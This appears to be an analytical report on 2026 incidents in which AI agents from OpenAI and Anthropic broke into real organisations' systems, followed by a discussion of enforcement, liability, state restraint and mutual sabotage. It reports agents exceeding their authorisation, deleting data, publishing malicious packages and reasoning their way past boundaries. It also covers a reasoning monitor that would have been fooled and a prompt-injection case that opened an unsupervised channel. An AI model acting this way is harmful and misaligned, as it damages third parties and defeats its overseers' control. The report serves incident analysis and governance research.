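An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government system on June 19, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. There it went beyond the public section, read internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

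This incident did far less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but in one way it is more worrying. A company that gives an agent a hacking exercise knows it has to contain the agent. Few people would expect an agent doing ordinary office work, such as looking up medical spending, to break into a government server.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs and had documented it by August 12. It emailed the Australian government on September 10, at an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach to the public and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

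The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's plans for a regulator that could punish companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case, including one to make it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

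That proposal would fill a gap, because hacking laws usually require a person who intended to gain access, and here no person did. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. He called the breach "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The response may do more to deter future violations than to punish this one.

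### The Claude models that were told it was a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. A fourth came to light in August. In each test, the instructions told the model to find a hidden piece of information and said that it was in a simulation without internet access. An outside company had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left the internet available. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

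The four models treated boundaries differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task.

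At first Anthropic thought the cases were closer to operational failures than to misaligned behavior, because the models kept calling their surroundings simulated. It revised that judgment in September after more careful experiments, in which it reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and varied the evidence the model saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real did not make the model much less aggressive, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task's history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue.

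This is a problem for any norm that relies on an agent's own judgment. If a model can persuade itself that a boundary isn't real, it can break the rule while apparently believing that the rule applies. Its reasoning can also mislead others. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor too.

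In the same experiments, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so it responded to evidence about permission but hadn't checked whether it had any. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might have prevented that incident.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its review began. On July 27 it told the organizations it could reach, and on July 30 it told the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later changes and mentions another case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. In that case, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

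### How long the victims waited

| Intrusion | Who discovered it | Time before the developer told the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The victim | 10 days |
| Medicare portal, June | The developer | 83 days |
| First three Claude incidents, from April | The developer | At least 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Fourth Claude incident, January | The developer | More than six months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim had noticed and gone public. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected anything. Most of the delay came before the developers knew, whereas between states it usually comes from attribution. But OpenAI took another 29 days to send an email after it had documented the Medicare breach.

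US law did not require that email or any other disclosure of such incidents by OpenAI, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the worst (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission had received a report about another case, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki. After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

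### Failures without a rate

These incidents prove that AI agents can enter other people's systems without being told to, but they can't establish how often this happens. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But in many of those runs, the model may have had no open route to the internet or no reason to look for one. When Anthropic later built a test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Neither the review nor the test measures how likely an agent is to break into a system during real work, because that depends on how often the work puts it in a similar position.

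The tests also lacked protections that customers' agents have. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking exercises could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic expects that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked its incidents. This is reassuring about ordinary users' agents, but less so about open-weight models run without such protections.

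A count of incidents would also make a company that searched less appear safer, because it would report fewer break-ins. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed the fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The developers also control most of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. The first warning signs appeared in May. Anthropic has promised METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Both companies could at least reconstruct what their agents had done because they had kept records. An operator running an agent on its own machines may not keep any.

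## Enforcement proposals: who could make AI systems keep to the rule

OpenAI and Anthropic did most of the investigating after their agents' break-ins in 2026 and chose most of the consequences. This arrangement can't work if the developer is careless, hostile or impossible to identify. Other possible enforcers include marketplaces, insurers, courts and foreign governments.

An enforcer's options depend on which rules the parties already share. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort systems of interacting agents into three tiers on this basis.

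| Tier | Example | Who can enforce a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | A company's internal help-desk agents | The owner | Agents act faster than people can check |
| Agreed joint rules | Sellers' agents in a marketplace | Each owner, plus whoever runs the marketplace | Members can't see inside each other's systems |
| Open environment | Personal agents on the public internet | Each owner, over its own agents only | Nobody can identify every agent or order a shutdown |

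A company can change tiers without noticing. If it builds a service desk for human customers and a customer sends an AI agent instead, the company is dealing with a system it only partly governs.

### When one company owns the agents

A company that owns all the agents can tell them what to do, limit what they can access and switch them off. The agents' developer can also train them to respect boundaries. This training acts before a violation happens and applies to every copy. But Patell and Guest note that training sometimes fails to make a model follow its specification. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The developer of an open-weight model can include a rule against intrusion in the model's specification, but can't make the people who download the model keep that rule.

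Access controls don't depend on the agent's judgment, though an agent can get around them by having another agent act for it. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent receiving work from another agent tends to assume that somebody approved the work. A company can reduce this risk by giving each new agent only some of the permissions of the agent that created it, and by checking important requests against what a person authorized.

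People can't check every action, however. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions an hour and a reviewer can judge one a minute, the company would need about 167 reviewers. Realistically, it can require human approval only for a few actions with serious consequences.

The owner may also not want to stop an intrusion that benefits it. Reid and colleagues leave aside cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, but a non-interference norm would have to deal with those cases.

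### When several companies accept joint rules

Shared rules can work across boundaries. A flight from Sydney to Singapore, for example, involves two national regulators, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. A marketplace for AI agents could similarly set rules for its members and suspend those that break them.

An enforcer would first have to find out who did what. Each company keeps records of its own agents, and those records may not fit together when something goes wrong between two companies. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system that links every agent to an owner, and a log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company would sign the records of its own agents' actions.

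A signature proves that a company stands behind a record, but the record may still be false. In the earlier freight port example, Alder could sign a log that leaves out the deletion of Birch's bookings. The port would need its own record of the deletion to detect the omission.

Some violations come from outdated permissions. In one of the report's examples, a company authorizes its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only once, when negotiations began several days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has done nothing wrong and may already be preparing the order. A final check before the purchase would prevent the violation, and a cooling-off period would give the buyer time to cancel.

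Delays could also help with boundary violations. If the port held every large deletion for an hour, Birch could stop it, and nobody would have to work out a suitable punishment afterwards. But delaying deletions wouldn't prevent copying, and once a competitor has a customer list, Birch can't make it secret again.

Joint rules also apply only to dealings the marketplace can monitor. Security researchers at Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection to an attacker's Telegram bot and take messages from it. An agent could use the same kind of connection to continue its dealings outside a supervised marketplace.

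Companies could look for such weaknesses by testing their agents together. SIPRI observes that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to do this. It proposes neutral test environments for agents from different developers, and a "social contract" of behavioral norms between agents. The tests would be easier to arrange than the contract, because competitors can agree to test their agents before they agree on how the agents should behave.

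### Identity and reputation in the open

On the public internet, an agent that breaks a rule can return under another name. Technical standards for digital credentials already exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted organization that issues them to agents. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no obvious place to get credentials for them.

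Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, solved much of a similar problem for websites by issuing certificates that let browsers verify a site's address. An equivalent for agents would need funding, broad acceptance and a way to cancel credentials. Cancelling them is hard when no central provider is in touch with everyone who might check them. Credentials that expire quickly are a partial solution, but they work badly for agents that run for months.

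Payment companies have made more progress. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets the merchant and the banks recognize when an agent has made a purchase for a cardholder. This works because every card already belongs to a known customer. An intruder doesn't need to pay for anything, so the service wouldn't identify it.

Reputation can discourage violations only if agents can't fake it. In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that appear to be independent. Suppose an agent has ten real reviews, four of them good. If its owner creates 90 other agents that each give it a good review, its approval rate rises from 40% to 94%. Counting the 90 as one review would lower the rate to 45%, but the reputation system can do this only if it can detect that they share an owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could find only about 17,000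 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, nearly 90 per person.

Giving each person a single basic credential would make this kind of fraud harder, but it would require checking identity documents or something similar, which many people would reasonably dislike. Language models also tend to give praise too much weight when they summarize others' reports. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that both resisted Sybil attacks and corrected for this bias.

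The safest approach for now is to treat every unfamiliar agent as a possible attacker. A company can also give its own agent a narrow task and few permissions, so that a successful attack does little harm. Restricting the agent this way protects the company's boundary but doesn't enforce a norm on anyone else, and it makes the agent less useful.

An agent that nobody controls would be even harder to stop. If it could copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown, no single authority could switch off every copy. Cloud providers and the operators of tool directories could cut off the copies they found, but they have no common procedure for this. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator whose emergency shutdown interrupted other people's business.

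### Liability, insurance and courts

Legal liability falls on people and companies, so relaunching an agent doesn't remove it. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists liability, insurance and procurement standards among the tools that could encourage responsible behavior. Under a procurement standard, for example, a hospital could refuse to buy agents from developers that don't keep adequate records.

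Liability is a weak deterrent for a company that can't pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $1 million has an agent with a 1% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $10,000. It has little financial reason to spend $50,000 to make the agent safe, even if that would eliminate the risk.

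Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that covered the full damage would have to charge about $5 million, so the company would either make the agent safe or stop using it. But the insurer would need to know that the risk is about 1%, and nobody has reliable figures on how often agents break into other systems during ordinary work. Without them, the insurer might charge far too little or refuse to cover agents at all.

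Courts can settle disputes that no formula covered in advance, such as the one between Amazon and Perplexity. But they need a defendant, usually one who did something wrong. Reid and colleagues leave legal doctrine to lawyers but identify cases that will test it, including harm from many reasonable actions with no decisive contributor, and agents that outlive their owners. Liability is probably the best of these tools against an established company in a country with working courts. It is little use against a foreign government, which can ignore the court, as Russia did when the International Court of Justice ordered it to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

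### Could a dominant state promise restraint?

Patell and Guest examine the hardest case between states, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise would cover only the gravest violations of a non-interference norm, leaving room for spying and smaller intrusions. They argue that the promise would serve American interests, since a frightened rival might start a preventive war. The Cold War offers precedents, since the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even though this made them less suited to winning a war.

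One way to make a promise more believable is a costly signal, an action whose expense reveals something about a government's intentions or changes its incentives. The signal works only if the expense would affect an aggressive government differently from a restrained one. Suppose a rival's preventive war would cost the United States 20. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. If paying 15 up front would prevent the war, the restrained government would pay, but so would the aggressive one, which would pay as much as 120 to avoid the war and gain the 100. The rival would therefore learn nothing about American intentions from the payment.

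The penalty therefore has to apply only if a government breaks its promise. In this example, a public commitment would restrain the aggressive government if breaking it led to a loss of at least 100. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries may have little influence over a state that already dominates them.

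Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may mean little once AI has made the United States far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, which is called the type-shift problem. A president who sincerely promises restraint may leave office or begin to want domination once it becomes possible. Regular diplomacy can provide fresh evidence only of a government's present intentions.

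Material collateral might be more convincing than reputation. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money would eventually have to be returned, and an aggressive government could wait until then to attack. The United States might still recapture the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival. It would also be hard to set an amount of collateral large enough to deter an attack but small enough for Congress to accept.

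A penalty could also be automatic. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a procedure under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, although Russia and China refused to accept the result. A similar mechanism for AI might cut power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. A false alarm could then disable the country's defenses, so an enemy would have a strong reason to fake one.

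### Making the promise impossible to break

Foreclosure guarantees would go further than penalties by removing the ability to break the promise. The United States could build AI systems that lack the skills needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use them. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack. A missile that disables itself over another country's territory would be simpler, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

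Rivals would have to verify the systems they knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed. An AI system that never designs a weapon may still make discoveries in ordinary scientific research that others can turn into one. AI systems also help to build their successors, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. A developer that made a model's principles permanent might be unable to correct mistakes, and someone else could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

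A more modest proposal is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, in the UN Charter and elsewhere, and the specification would extend that promise to its AI systems. The rule could be a useful signal even if the government could remove it, especially if changes required a public process. However, the specification would need to define sovereignty. Britain and the African Union disagree about whether a state violates sovereignty by copying files from another state's ministry, and an AI system told to respect sovereignty would have to follow one view or the other.

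Congress could add legal obstacles to a first strike, though existing definitions of war may not cover a strike carried out by AI. One past bill would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over within an hour.

Patell and Guest claim only that governments should weigh restraint against other strategies, not that it is the best one. They think a credible promise would be difficult, and might require technical breakthroughs, if rivals are confident that America will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it against them. They are more hopeful about rivals that are less sure.

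A rival is easier to reassure while it still doubts that America will gain a decisive advantage from AI. Suppose the rival would start a preventive war if it saw more than a 20% chance of being destroyed. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that America will get one if so, and a 90% chance that America would then destroy it. Multiplied together, these give a 22.5% chance of destruction, so the rival attacks. Measures that lowered the last figure to 70% would reduce the chance of destruction to 17.5% and prevent the war. If the rival were certain that America would get the advantage, the same measures would have to lower that figure from 90% to 20% or less. Restraint therefore looks most feasible early on, and it could fail later if progress in AI removes the rival's doubts.

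### Stability through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy data centers with missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that such a system is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects.

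This proposal relies on interference to enforce the rule. States would protect their own survival by accepting that their AI projects could be attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as a defense against it. But the state carrying out the sabotage would also decide whether the threat was real. American officials made that kind of judgment about Iraq in 2003 and were wrong about its weapons.

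*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, cites an older proposal that avoids part of this problem. In 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on advanced AI development, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centers that violated it. The signatories would have agreed on the rule in advance, but a country outside the agreement could still be attacked.

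Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM has no clear line whose crossing would trigger a response, because AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states can treat fully autonomous AI research as the line. They add that deterrence doesn't always need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

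That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a country can easily avoid attacking the American power grid, while every major developer wants AI to do more of its research. If the share of research done by AI rose from 50% to 90% and then to 99%, the two sides could disagree in good faith about when the research became fully autonomous.

States would also have to see what their rivals were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which China buys advanced chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Officials could also miss a real race, because better algorithms are harder to observe than data centers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a capable model that needed relatively little computing power.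 If a breakthrough took only days, even good spies might report it too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the change to take months or years, and argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to add inspections and to discuss in advance what would provoke them. States would fear each other even without MAIM, but a state that had prepared sabotage and thought it legitimate could act more quickly on a mistaken fear.

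Their argument about attribution is stronger. Sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who was responsible, so MAIM, unlike nuclear retaliation, doesn't depend on tracing the attack. But anonymous sabotage would badly damage a non-interference norm. The victim might blame the wrong country, and nobody could tell whether the saboteur was trying to preserve the balance of power or get ahead.

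The threat may not deter much either. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers sabotage. If that were the only penalty, a state might as well continue and hope the sabotage failed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack would be expensive and slow it down, and that refusing all inspections would reveal hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. But those measures could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would attack an American data center when the United States might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

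Better security would make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile strikes alone. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to limit how much they harden their projects. But developers also need strong security to keep criminals from stealing their models and to keep their own agents from taking over their computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

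Two of these RAND critics, Mueller and Mazarr, would rather make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. These ideas fit a non-interference norm much better. But a well-protected project could still alarm a rival, which might see it as preparation for dominance, so these measures would probably work best with inspections.

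Inspections could also make MAIM compatible with the norm. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that mutual fear will lead states to accept verification and enforceable agreements. If two countries agreed to let inspectors into their data centers and to shut down certain projects, neither would violate the other's boundary, because both would have consented. Until states make such agreements, MAIM more plausibly describes what frightened states might do than a rule they could safely follow.

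### What exists in December 2026

Governments and companies have begun to build some of these arrangements, but none of the following has much power to punish.

| Arrangement | Could it detect a boundary violation? | Could it punish one? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | Possibly, if they examine records of what agents did | No |
| Evaluators embedded at AI companies | Yes, within the access they have | Only through publicity |
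| US-China channel for AI incidents | No, but it could help explain one | No |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord isn't limited to the vastly superhuman systems that MAIM is about. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

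An audit could reveal that a company had ignored warnings like those OpenAI missed before its agents entered Hugging Face. It would be less likely to uncover a particular break-in unless the auditors searched the agents' activity themselves.

Embedded evaluators have a better chance. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. These evaluators can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Delay is a particular problem if the information concerns a break-in the victim doesn't know about. An agreement could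 solve this by requiring evaluators to tell the victim immediately, even if the public report comes later.

After a summit in September, the American and Chinese governments made plans for regular talks about AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems, officials in Beijing could use the channel to ask whether Washington was behind it. A quick and honest answer might prevent retaliation. But Washington might not know the answer, since OpenAI took almost two months to document its agent's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal.
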